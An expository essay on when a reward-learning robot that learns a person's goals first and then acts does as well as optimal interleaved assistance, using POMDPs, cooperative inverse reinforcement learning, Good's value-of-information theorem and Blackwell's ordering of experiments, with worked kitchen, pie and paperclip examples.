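# When learning a person's goals first and acting second is as good as optimal assistance

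## Reward learning, assistance and the gap between them

Reward learning and assistance are two designs for a machine that has to act for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. A reward-learning machine first works out what the person wants and then acts on its conclusion. An assistance machine can mix learning and acting in any order. For example, it might fetch something, see what the person does with it, ask a question, and then fetch something else. Both designs come from reinforcement learning, the part of AI in which a machine picks actions to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. A handwritten reward function determines the best behaviour in every possible situation, but nobody who writes one has thought through all of those situations, as the DeepMind research scientist Rohin Shah pointed out in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. In both designs, the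 machine therefore has to learn the reward from the person.

Assistance is more general than reward learning. A machine that can mix questions with actions can also ask all its questions first, so if both machines plan perfectly, reward learning can at best match assistance. When it does worse, the size of the gap depends on the problem.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described a machine that helps a person whose goal it cannot see. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player who can choose to teach the machine. For years, most worked examples had around ten possible goals or fewer. Then Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible houses. People who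 built with it rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper.

### A robot, a kitchen and a hidden wish

Suppose Alice is about to make either a cake or a stew, and her household robot can bring up the mixing bowl or the stewpot from the cellar. The robot gets a reward of 1 for bringing the right vessel, −1 for bringing the wrong one, since Alice has to clear it out of her way, and 0 for doing nothing.

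The usual description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. In the version that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give, it has four parts:

- a set S of states (here, where the bowl, the pot and the ingredients are);
- a set A of actions (fetch the bowl, fetch the pot, wait);
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
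- a reward function R(s, a).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 often shrinks later rewards.

The problem is trivial if the robot knows that Alice wants a cake. Otherwise, we represent everything it doesn't know with a reward parameter θ, and the reward becomes R(s, a; θ). In the kitchen, θ has two values, cake and stew, but it can be much more complex. For a programming assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program has to pass.

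The robot's knowledge of θ at any moment is its belief b, a probability for each possible value. Say it starts at one half for each. Alice's behaviour depends on what she wants, so everything she does is evidence. Write π^H(a | s, θ) for the probability that she does a in state s when her wish is θ. When the robot sees her do a, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a \mid s,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\pi^H(a \mid s,\theta')}$$

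Fern and colleagues use this same rule to update their assistant's estimate of the goal after each of the person's actions. In an invented example, a robot initially thinks Alice is equally likely to be making a cake or a stew. She takes out flour first nine times in ten for a cake and three times in ten for a stew, to thicken it, and otherwise takes out onions. If she takes out flour, cake has weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and stew 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the robot's belief in cake rises to 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. If she takes out onions, that belief falls to 0.05/0.40 = 0.125.

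How much the robot learns from seeing the flour depends on what Alice would have done if she had wanted the other dish. If she also started nine stews in ten with flour, seeing it would leave the robot's belief at one half. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence on the person's whole policy, as well as on the action the robot saw, as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

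A belief also lets the robot work out the value of waiting, which a best guess does not. If the robot assigns probability p to cake, fetching the bowl has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. At p = 0.5 this is zero, so the robot gains nothing by moving. If it waits for Alice's first move, it sees flour with probability 0.6 and fetches the bowl for an expected 0.5, or it sees onions with probability 0.4 and fetches the pot for an expected 0.75. The expected reward of waiting is therefore 0.6. Waiting helps here only because the robot can predict that its belief will change, which it could not do if it stored only "probably cake" or "probably stew".

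### Assistance as a problem with a hidden state

An assistance problem is a decision problem in which the robot maximises the person's reward while θ stays hidden and the person is part of the environment. In Fern and colleagues' version, a starting state and a goal are drawn at random, and the person and the robot then take turns. The person follows a fixed policy that depends on the state and the goal and "need not be optimal in any sense". The person may be clumsy or forgetful, so long as the robot knows how clumsy or forgetful. The robot sees the state and everything the person does, and its policy may depend on that entire history, because any part of it might be evidence about the goal.

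No new theory is necessary to solve such a problem. Fix θ for a moment. Alice's reply to each robot action then has known probabilities, so one can fold it into the transition function:

$$P(s', a^H \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{\tilde s} T(s, a^R, \tilde s)\;\pi^H(a^H \mid \tilde s, \theta)\;T(\tilde s, a^H, s')$$

The robot acts, and the kitchen moves to an intermediate state s̃. Alice sees s̃ and acts, and the kitchen moves to s′. From the robot's side, Alice is now part of the environment. Each value of θ gives an ordinary Markov decision process, and all of these processes share the same states. Fern and colleagues describe the assistant as acting in one of them without being able to observe which one.

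That is a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent never sees the state, only observations that depend on it. The full state here is the pair (s, θ). The robot sees s but never θ, which stays fixed, and each of Alice's actions is an observation that bears on θ. *NOPA* (2023), a home assistant, has the same structure, with a visible world state and a hidden goal. Its helper scores a situation by the probability that the goal is now met, given everything the other agent has done so far, minus a penalty for the helper's own action.

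Two facts about POMDPs carry over. First, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, once the robot has the present state and a correctly computed belief, the rest of the history cannot improve its choices. Second, the framework treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information in the same way. The office robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' example spends time and energy when it stops to ask the way, and it learns that it is in a dead end when it hits the wall.

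The description is exact, but the problem it describes can be very hard to solve. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. This holds even when the world has no randomness of its own. They add that their worst cases are artificial, because the person's actions in them reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use it.

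An assistance game differs in that it optimises Alice's behaviour as well as the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this version also reduces to a POMDP, though a different one, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where Θ is the set of possible values of θ. Its single decision maker is an imaginary coordinator who gives both Alice and the robot their policies before Alice learns θ. They concede that nobody can program a real person in that way. The two versions become the same problem if we fix a model of the person inside the game and look for the robot's best response, which is how Laidlaw and colleagues train their Minecraft assistant.

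### What a reward learner hands over

In his TalkRL interview, Shah described reward learning as a system of two modules. The first interacts with the person and estimates the reward function, possibly as a distribution over possible rewards. The second takes this estimate and acts to maximise expected reward under it, without asking the person any more questions.

This is a respectable design because it passes on a distribution instead of a single guess. In the kitchen, the acting module receives "cake 0.75, stew 0.25", computes an average reward of 0.5 for the bowl and −0.5 for the pot, and fetches the bowl. If the cellar also held a saucepan that would do passably for either dish, the module could choose that. But it cannot treat its uncertainty as temporary. It will learn nothing more about θ, so only the average reward of each course of action matters, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues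 prove for a robot that works alone after a period of instruction.

Shah also distinguished how engineers train a system from what the system does once it is running. The gap between the designs concerns the running system, however it was trained. Learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a machine's behaviour, is a way of training, and he thinks it can produce a system that behaves like either an assistance machine or a reward learner. Laidlaw and colleagues are more concerned about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots. They argue that it discourages a model from asking a clarifying question because it rewards single replies that people rate highly.

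The interviewer was puzzled by the claim that two-phase assistance is equivalent to reward learning, and asked Shah about it. Shah answered that the equivalence holds for assistance that is both two-phase and communicative. He didn't go through the technical definitions of these words, but said they mean roughly what one would expect. On that reading, "two-phase" means that the robot first gathers information about θ, then acts on the world without learning anything more. "Communicative" means that the first phase only conveys information, through questions, answers or perhaps a demonstration, and leaves the kitchen unchanged.

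Under these definitions, reward learning and two-phase communicative assistance are equivalent. Given a reward learner, the robot can ask the questioning module's questions in the first phase, compute its belief b over rewards, and then act as the acting module would given the state and b. This is a policy for an assistance problem because b is a function of the history. Conversely, any two-phase communicative assistance policy gives a reward learner. Its rule for choosing questions is the questioning module. In the second phase, the best action depends on the past only through the state and the belief. The questions don't change the state, so the robot only needs to carry forward its belief over rewards, which the acting module takes as input. If the questions had changed the state of the kitchen, the robot would also have had to consider those effects when choosing them, and questioning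 could no longer be separated cleanly from acting.

Splitting an agent into two modules is harmless in itself. Kaelbling and colleagues split every POMDP agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which picks an action from the belief. Laidlaw and colleagues also separate prediction from action, and they credit this separation for much of their assistant's success. But in both designs the two modules operate at every step, and the one that chooses actions accounts for future changes in belief when it plans. Reward learning instead splits time once, into a learning phase and then an acting phase. Shah traced the benefit of assistance to this difference, because an assistant's plan can depend on the expectation of learning something later.

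### The gap and why it is never negative

Let Π be the set of all policies open to the robot in an assistance problem, and Π₂ the set of two-phase policies. Write V(π) for the expected sum of rewards when the robot follows π, averaged over the prior on θ, over Alice's behaviour and over chance in the world. The gap is

$$\text{gap} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi)$$

The gap is at least zero. Let π₂ be the best two-phase policy. It selects each action from the history so far, using the questioning rule before the handover and the acting rule after it, so it belongs to Π. The best policy in Π therefore scores at least V(π₂). This proof doesn't depend on the size of Π or the form of the rewards.

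Real reward learners may fall further behind optimal assistance than the gap indicates, because the gap is calculated for the best two-phase policy, whose questions are chosen to improve the actions that follow. A questioning module designed only to estimate θ accurately will usually choose worse questions.

The proof rests on three conditions. Both maxima use the same V, so the two robots start from the same prior and face the same time limit and the same penalties. V is the true expected reward, which means that the planner's model of Alice is correct; a planner with a wrong model maximises something else, and then the order can reverse. The proof also assumes that each robot uses the best policy in its set, but a search may not find the best policy in the larger set. Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to train a Minecraft assistant that had a memory and was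 free to watch and build in any order. The assistant built 0.0 percent of the goal house, give or take 0.8. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lowered its reward, so it settled on building little or nothing. The set did contain a better policy, because their own algorithm, in the same game with the same simulated person, built 27 percent of the house and cut the person's building actions from about 200 to 158.

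The argument also requires Alice's policy to be the same whichever robot she has. It still holds if she and the robot coordinate perfectly, because a pair with a two-phase robot is one of the pairs they could have chosen. But if she adjusts separately to the robot she gets, the two robots no longer face the same problem. For example, she might explain herself far more carefully if she knows the robot will stop listening after five minutes. Results that hold for one decision maker can fail when there are two. For a single agent, the value of information is never negative, for much the same reason that the gap is not: the agent can always ignore what it has learned. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) reports a result for games in which the players do not see everything, and notes that it seems to contradict this classic theorem.

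### Three ways to have a first phase

The size of the gap depends on what a two-phase robot may decide for itself. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) studies a company choosing between two website layouts and sorts its strategies into nested sets. In the smallest set, the company fixes the length of the trial in advance. In a larger one, it decides when to stop the trial based on the results, then shows the chosen layout regardless of how visitors respond. In the largest, it may switch layouts at any time. Each set contains the one before, so the best strategy in a larger set does at least as well as the best in a smaller one. The gap between a two-phase strategy and the best strategy in the largest set is therefore at least as large for a fixed-length trial as for one the company can stop.

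In the kitchen example, suppose the extractor fan is loud and the robot hears Alice's answer to "cake or stew?" correctly four times in five. Each question reduces the reward by 0.05 for the time and patience it takes. The rewards for the vessels are as before, and the robot starts out thinking cake and stew equally likely.

A robot that must fix the number of questions in advance does best by asking three and going with the majority, which is right 89.6 percent of the time. A robot that may stop when it chooses does best by asking until one answer is two ahead of the other. It is right 94.1 percent of the time and asks only 2.94 questions on average, because it stops early when the answers agree and continues when they conflict. A robot that can keep learning after it acts asks questions in the same way, fetches the vessel, and then watches Alice. If she pushes the bowl aside, it brings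 the pot, so a wrong first choice yields −1 + 1 = 0 instead of −1.

| What the robot may do | Expected reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the number of questions in advance | 0.642 | 0.152 |
| Stop asking when it chooses, then only act | 0.735 | 0.059 |
| Ask, act and watch in any order | 0.794 | – |

More than half of the larger gap comes from the rigid timetable, and a reward learner can recover that part and still be a reward learner. The remaining 0.059 comes from not looking at Alice's face after the handover.

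Learning can also stop because the person leaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model apprenticeship this way, with a learning phase in which the human and the robot take turns acting and a deployment phase in which the robot works alone. The robot doesn't control when the first phase ends. Suppose that Alice answers by telephone from an airport over an equally bad line, boards her plane after the third answer, and leaves the robot to cook. The robot's best policy is to stop after two answers if they agree and ask a third time if they don't, for an expected reward of 0.676. It can't learn more about her wishes from anything in the kitchen, so no other order of work would do better, and the gap against a robot that stops when it chooses is zero. The expected reward is still 0.118 lower than it would be with Alice present throughout. This loss comes from comparing two different problems, one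 in which Alice stays and one in which she leaves, so no improvement in the robot's policy can recover it.

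## A robot that can ask everything before it starts

On TalkRL, Shah illustrated the advantage of assistance with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot can't reach her to ask. If Alice is at home instead and will answer any question before the robot starts baking, the advantage disappears. A robot that asks all its questions first, then bakes without learning anything more, does as well as any robot could.

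This seems obvious for a single pie. An interleaved robot might roll out the crust, ask "Apple?", hear no, wash the berries, ask "Blueberry or cherry?" and fill the pie. A two-phase robot can ask both questions before it starts and then bake the same pie in the same way. The same argument also covers days with hundreds of decisions, kitchen accidents, unreliable answers and steps that can't be undone.

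### The envelope proof

The proof uses three assumptions:

- Questions are free: asking one costs no reward, uses no time and leaves the physical situation unchanged.
- Answers keep. Alice's answer to a question depends on θ and on her own slips. It doesn't depend on when the robot asks, on the state of the kitchen, or on what else the robot has asked or done.
- Working reveals nothing that the answers don't already contain. If x stands for all the answers together, and h for everything the robot has seen in the kitchen so far, then P(θ | x, h) = P(θ | x).

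Because Alice's answers don't depend on when the robot asks, we can imagine that she writes them all in advance and seals each one in an envelope. If the robot might ask the same question twice and get different answers, each time has its own envelope. Let π be any policy that interleaves questions with actions.

1. Before the day begins, chance fixes θ and the contents of every envelope. For the robot that follows π, asking a question at three in the afternoon is now the same as opening the matching envelope at three in the afternoon.
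2. Put a second robot in an identical kitchen, with the same θ, the same letters and the same luck, so that if one oven runs hot, the other does too. It opens every envelope at the start and lays the letters face down on the counter. This costs nothing, and the kitchen is as it was.
3. The second robot then follows π, except that where π tells it to ask a question, it turns over the matching letter. As long as the two robots have done the same things so far, they have read the same letters and seen the same events, so π gives them the same next move and the two kitchens respond alike. They therefore stay in step all day.
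4. Both robots take the same physical actions in the same order, and neither pays for a question. They earn the same reward whatever θ, the letters and the luck turn out to be, so their expected rewards are equal.
5. The second robot's policy is two-phase. All its questions come before its first physical action, and nothing it sees afterwards teaches it anything about θ that the letters don't.

For every interleaved policy, then, there is a two-phase policy with the same expected reward, so the best two-phase policy is at least as good as the best interleaved one. It can never be better, so the gap between them is zero here.

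The second robot leaves letters face down that it could read at once. A sensible two-phase robot reads them all and plans accordingly, so it scores at least as well as the second robot. If how the kitchen works doesn't depend on θ or on the letters, it doesn't have to keep the letters. It can carry only its belief about θ into the acting phase, as a reward learner does.

### Taking the assumptions away

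Step 4 fails if asking a question carries a penalty. The second robot has incurred the penalty for every envelope, while the first may have left some sealed, for instance because it found the flour bin empty before asking anything.

Step 1 fails if Alice can't write out her answers in advance. She may not know whether she wants blueberry until she smells it in the kitchen. Or she may be at the office, as in Shah's story, so the robot has to do some of the work before it hears from her. Asking many questions can also make her answers less reliable. If Alice answers the first two carefully and the rest at random, a robot that asks everything at the start gets different answers from one that asks only two questions and chooses the second based on what has happened since the first.

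If working reveals something about θ, steps 1 to 4 still hold, and the second robot can still earn the same reward by copying the first. But copying means reacting to Alice's frown over the cherries just as the first robot does, so the second robot is still learning about θ while it works. Step 5 then fails, because the copy is no longer a two-phase policy.

The two-phase robot can do as well as the optimal one even when a step of the argument fails. Suppose that asking a question lowers the reward by the same amount whenever the robot asks it, and that every good policy would ask it. Both robots then lose that amount once, so they do equally well.

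### Two unreliable letters

The proof doesn't rely on actions being reversible, and it doesn't require the robot to end up knowing what Alice wants. An invented example shows both. Alice is equally likely to want an apple, blueberry or cherry pie. The right pie scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a mixed-fruit pie 0.5 whatever she wanted. The robot must also choose between a plain crust, which suits apple, and a sweet one, which suits blueberry and cherry, and it can't change the crust afterwards. The wrong crust lowers the score by 0.2, except with mixed fruit, which goes with either.

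Alice has answered two questions, "Which filling?" and "Which fruit shall I thaw?", in handwriting that is hard to read. Each letter appears to name the right fruit with probability 0.8 and each of the other two fruits with probability 0.1, and the errors in the two letters are independent.

If the robot reads one letter and bakes the pie it names, it is right 80 percent of the time, for an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it reads both, the letters agree with probability 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. When they agree, they are right 97 percent of the time, and the named pie has an expected reward of 0.94. When they disagree, each of the two named fruits has a probability of only 0.47, so the robot should make the mixed pie for a reward of 0.5. The expected reward from reading both letters is therefore 0.66 × 0.94 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.79.

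| What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Reads nothing and makes the mixed pie | 0.50 |
| Reads one letter, then bakes | 0.60 |
| Makes a sweet crust, reads both letters, then fills it | 0.746 |
| Reads one letter, makes the matching crust, reads the other, then fills it | 0.79 |
| Reads both letters, then makes the crust and fills it | 0.79 |

The last two robots tie, although one is interleaved and the other is two-phase. The crust can't be undone, but it harms only the robot that makes it before reading anything. That robot loses 0.2 whenever both letters say apple, which happens 22 percent of the time. An irreversible step is dangerous when the robot learns something relevant after taking it. A robot that has read every letter has nothing left to learn, so it gains nothing by keeping its options open.

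Even with both letters, on about a third of days the robot can't tell which of two pies Alice wants. A robot that knew θ would earn 1, so the regret against that benchmark is 0.21. The gap between learning first and optimal assistance is still zero, because a robot that interleaved learning and acting in this kitchen would be just as uncertain. Better handwriting would raise the reward.

### Why an extra letter never hurts

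The envelope proof relies on the robot being able to ignore a letter it has read. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good used the same idea to show that a rational agent should never refuse free evidence. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when both may be correct given the evidence behind them. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof line by line.

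Suppose an agent has to choose among some actions and can first see the result of a free experiment. Let f(j, k) be the part of the expected utility of action j that comes from the cases in which the experiment has result k. If the agent doesn't look, it has to take one action for all results, and its best expected utility is the largest total over k that any single j can offer. If it does look, it can choose the best j separately for each k. Good's proof comes down to the inequality

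$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

In the pie example, reading the first letter is an experiment with three equally likely results. Baking apple contributes 0.6/3 = 0.2 if the letter says apple and −0.8/3 = −0.267 for each of the other two results, for a total of −0.333. Blueberry and cherry have the same total by symmetry. Mixed fruit contributes 0.5/3 for every result, for a total of 0.5, so a robot that doesn't read the letter makes the mixed pie. A robot that reads it bakes the pie the letter names, which contributes 0.2 for each result, for a total of 0.6.

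The two sides are equal when one action is best whatever the experiment shows. Torsell requires the whole set of best actions to be the same after every result, but one shared best action is enough. A robot that values questions one at a time can wrongly conclude that none are worth asking. Suppose that Alice's handwriting is worse, and each letter is right with probability 0.7 and names each wrong fruit with probability 0.15. Acting on one letter now gives an expected reward of only 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the mixed pie, so the robot makes the mixed pie whatever the letter says. Either letter alone is therefore worth nothing. Yet the two together raise the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.68, because when they agree they are right 92 percent of the time. A robot that asked only questions whose answers could change its choice on their own would ask neither. If questions are free, the robot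 can avoid this mistake by asking them all.

Others had found the result earlier. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a version for repeated bets in 1931. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved it in a two-page note before he died in 1930. Brian Skyrms found the note in a Cambridge archive in 1986, and it was published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Good also answered an objection that fits the letters on the counter. The objection was that he had shown why an agent should gather new evidence, but not why it should use the evidence it already has. Good replied that stored evidence can be treated as a record. Consulting the record is itself an observation, so the theorem applies again if consulting it uses no time or other resources.

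Good's argument is about an agent that makes one choice, but a cook makes many. The argument still applies if an "action" is a complete plan for the rest of the day, including which envelopes to open and when. A robot that opens an envelope now can still follow any plan that would have opened it later, so by Good's argument its best plan is at least as good as if it had waited.

Well-known counterexamples to the theorem help show what "free" has to mean. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first find out who the villain is. She is right to refuse, because knowing would ruin the novel. Similarly, if Alice wants to be surprised, asking her which pie she wants isn't free, even if it takes no time and moves no flour, because it changes how much the pie is worth to her.

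In another counterexample, a reliable predictor puts money in one of two boxes before you choose between them. She puts $1 in the black box if she expects you to look out of the window before choosing, and $2 in the white box if she expects you not to. Suppose you think each prediction equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, for an expected $1. If you look, you become confident that she predicted it, so you take the black box, which had an expected value of only 50 cents by your estimate before looking. Alice could cause the same problem by basing her fruit purchases on whether she expects the robot to ask.

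Both cases violate conditions built into an assistance problem with free questions and a fixed θ, so the gap in such a problem is still zero. Imprecise beliefs are a more serious exception. Good's agent gives each hypothesis a single probability, but a robot with imprecise beliefs might be able to say only that the probability of cherry lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. According to *Can free evidence be bad*, Good's theorem doesn't hold for such beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories for them.

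Unreliable answers cause no such difficulty. The robot in the example reads a definite word and updates in the ordinary way, allowing for the chance that the word is wrong. But sometimes a letter is so smudged that the robot can't make out a definite word and only now leans towards cherry. Richard Jeffrey's "probability kinematics" is a rule for updating on such uncertain evidence, and Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's argument to an agent who follows it.

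### Blackwell's ordering

The third assumption in the envelope proof compares two sources of information, what Alice says at the start and what the robot might see later. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source is at least as good as another for every purpose. In his terms, an experiment is a list of probabilities, one for each result given each truth. Alice's first letter is an experiment with three truths and three results.

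Experiment X is at least as informative as experiment Y if a machine that doesn't know the truth can turn the result of X into a result of Y, by adding random noise or throwing something away. Statisticians then call Y a garbling of X. In symbols, there must be probabilities Q(y | x), which don't depend on θ, such that for every θ

$$P(y \mid \theta) = \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\,Q(y \mid x)$$

QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes a case with two possible truths and three results. For example, Alice might want apple or cherry, and her answer might sound like "apple", a mumble or "cherry". The probabilities of these answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if she wants apple, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 if she wants cherry. Replacing each mumble with "apple" or "cherry" by a coin toss gives a cruder answer that is right three times in four. No procedure can recover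 the original from the cruder version. If the robot starts at even odds, the original sometimes moves its belief in apple to 0.86 and sometimes leaves it at 0.5. The cruder answer always moves it to 0.75 or 0.25, and further noise can only pull those beliefs back towards 0.5.

Blackwell's theorem states that X is at least as informative as Y in this sense exactly when every decision maker, whatever the prior, the available actions and the rewards, expects to do at least as well with X as with Y. One direction holds because a robot with X can simulate a result of Y and then follow any rule written for Y. The simplest case is turning over a letter late, or never.

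The other direction is harder to prove. If X is not at least as informative as Y, then Y is strictly better in some decision problem. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many results. He also showed that if there are only two possible truths, one can compare experiments by their two kinds of error, such as mistaking apple for cherry and cherry for apple. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) gives a slightly stronger version that keeps the prior and the set of actions fixed and varies only the rewards. This is close to the robot's position, because the robot knows its kitchen but not what Alice values.

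Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked. A truthful answer to "Is it apple?" can't be turned into a truthful answer to "Is it cherry?", or the reverse. The first question is the useful one if the shop has only apples, and the second is if it has only cherries.

Having answers at least as informative as anything the robot could see while working is almost enough to make the gap zero, but an interleaved robot can read the letters and watch Alice as well. Suppose that the robot takes all three fruits out of the freezer before it makes the crust, and that Alice glances at the one she wants with probability 0.8 and at each of the others with probability 0.1, independently of her handwriting. The two letters are at least as informative as the glance, since one letter alone is exactly as informative. Yet a robot that uses both letters and the glance earns 0.864, against 0.79 for the letters alone,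 a gap of 0.074.

So the answers have to be at least as informative as the answers and the later observations combined. Equivalently, once the robot has read the letters, nothing it sees later can change its belief about θ, which is the third assumption of the envelope proof. Later observations can meet this condition even if they are informative about θ on their own. Suppose that Alice's daughter tells the robot what the first letter said, but misremembers it one time in three. Her report would help a robot that had no letters learn what Alice wants, but it is useless to a robot that has read the first letter, because her errors are added to the letter's own. Alice's glance is useful even after the letters because it is wrong on different occasions from them.

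Over a working day, the comparison must also account for when information arrives, because a signal that arrives at four o'clock can't guide a choice at noon. *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (de Oliveira, 2018) extends the theorem to information that arrives over time, using adapted garbling. Roughly, one stream of signals is an adapted garbling of another only if each of its signals can be generated from what the other stream has already delivered. A robot that has all its answers at the start automatically meets this timing requirement.

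### When the gap is zero

Putting these results together, a two-phase robot ties with the best interleaved one if the following conditions hold, and if both robots plan optimally with the same correct model of Alice:

- The robot can ask every useful question at the start, and the questions are free.
- Neither θ nor the answers depend on when or whether the robot asks, or on what it has done.
- The answers are at least as informative, in Blackwell's sense, as the answers combined with everything the robot could see while working.

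The last condition guarantees a tie for any rewards, so it may be stronger than a particular problem needs. If we know the rewards, it is enough that no later observation would change what the robot should do, which is the condition for equality in Good's theorem. For example, Alice's face may reveal halfway through the baking how she feels about cream, but if there is no cream in the house, the two-phase robot does just as well without that information.

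The same can happen with observations that bear directly on the choice of pie. Suppose Alice's glance at the thawing fruit is much less reliable, and lands on the right fruit with probability 0.4 and on each of the others with probability 0.3. If the letters say cherry and apple and she looks at the cherries, the probability of cherry rises from 0.47 to 0.54. But a single-fruit pie beats the mixed one only if its probability is above 0.75, so the robot still makes the mixed pie. If the letters agree on cherry and she looks at the apples, the probability of cherry is still 0.96, so the robot still makes the cherry pie. The glance changes no decision, so the gap is zero. It stays zero until the glance is right about 63 percent of the time, when it can raise one fruit's probability above 0.75 even though the letters disagree.

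That threshold depends on which pies the robot can bake. Without the mixed-fruit pie, a robot whose letters disagree does best to bake nothing, for a reward of 0, and the two letters together give an expected reward of 0.62. A probability of 0.54 is now enough to justify baking the cherry pie, so the same unreliable glance raises the expected reward to 0.64, which is 0.02 more than the two-phase robot gets.

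## Paperclips and staples: a person who is present only at the start

The robot in the pie kitchen could have mixed questions with baking, but it lost nothing by asking first. In other jobs, the person shows the robot something once and then leaves, so the robot has no choice about the order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a small game about making office supplies. The game can be solved by hand, and the solution depends on what the person does on her only turn.

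### Two items, then ninety

Suppose Alice needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Alice knows θ, but the robot initially thinks every value is equally likely. Alice goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends. If they make p paperclips and q staples in total, the reward is θp + (1 − θ)q.

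Making 50 of each is worth 50 for any value of θ. Making 90 paperclips is worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9, and making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − θ), which is more than 50 only if θ is below 4/9. A robot that knew θ would therefore make 50 of each when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise make 90 of whichever item Alice prefers.

A robot policy assigns one of three actions to each of Alice's three possible moves, so there are 27 policies. All of them are two-phase, because the robot can only watch during Alice's turn and sees nothing new during its own. The gap is therefore zero however much her move reveals, as it was when Alice answered by telephone and then boarded her plane.

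### The average reward is enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem, which has a short proof, is that once Alice has gone, the robot should act as though θ were equal to its average under the robot's belief. They extend a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Let π be a plan for the rest of the job, and let n_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The robot gets no more information about θ, and the way the world responds to its actions doesn't depend on θ either. So n_π is the same for every θ. If the robot's belief is b, the expected reward of the plan is

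$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\sum_{s,a} n_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a;\theta) \;=\; \sum_{s,a} n_\pi(s,a)\,\Big[\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R(s,a;\theta)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the average reward for taking a in s. The right-hand side is what π would earn in an ordinary decision problem whose known reward is that average. Since the two sides are equal for every plan, the plan that is best for the average reward is also best for the robot. If θ is continuous, an integral replaces the sum over θ.

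Ramachandran and Amir add that the same plan minimises expected regret relative to a robot that knows the reward. The informed robot's score doesn't depend on which plan the uncertain robot picks, so maximising expected reward is equivalent to minimising expected regret.

The average reward equals the reward at the average θ only if the reward is linear in θ, as it is for paperclips and staples. Suppose instead that Alice needs staples with legs of either 6 or 14 millimetres, with equal probability, and any other length is useless to her. A robot that made staples of the average length, 10 millimetres, would get no reward. A robot that maximises the average reward makes either 6 or 14 millimetre staples and is right half the time.

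The proof fails if the robot can learn during its own turn. If Alice came back and frowned at a pile of paperclips, a good robot would switch to staples, and would do so more often when θ was low. Then n_π would depend on θ and could no longer be taken outside the sum over θ. An interleaved robot gets its advantage from plans of this kind.

The theorem makes the robot's best choice in the office game easy to find. If the robot learns nothing from Alice, its expected value of θ is 1/2. Ninety of either item would then be worth 45 on average, while 50 of each is worth 50, so it makes 50 of each. Alice's two items are worth 1.5 on average if she makes the kind she prefers, so the expected total is 51.5.

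### What an expert's demonstration leaves out

Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator is an expert who simply does the task well. In this game, an expert makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2, when all three moves are worth the same to her.

A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two paperclips concludes that θ lies between 1/2 and 1, with an average of 3/4. Ninety paperclips then have an expected value of 67.5, so the robot makes them. If it sees two staples, it makes 90 staples. Together, Alice and the robot make 92 of the item she prefers, for a total expected value of 92 × 3/4 = 69.

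That is much better than 51.5, but the robot has learned only which item Alice prefers, not how strongly. If she barely prefers paperclips, 50 of each would be better. Alice could have shown this by making one of each, though an expert almost never does so. The robot would then have inferred that θ is 1/2 and made 50 of each.

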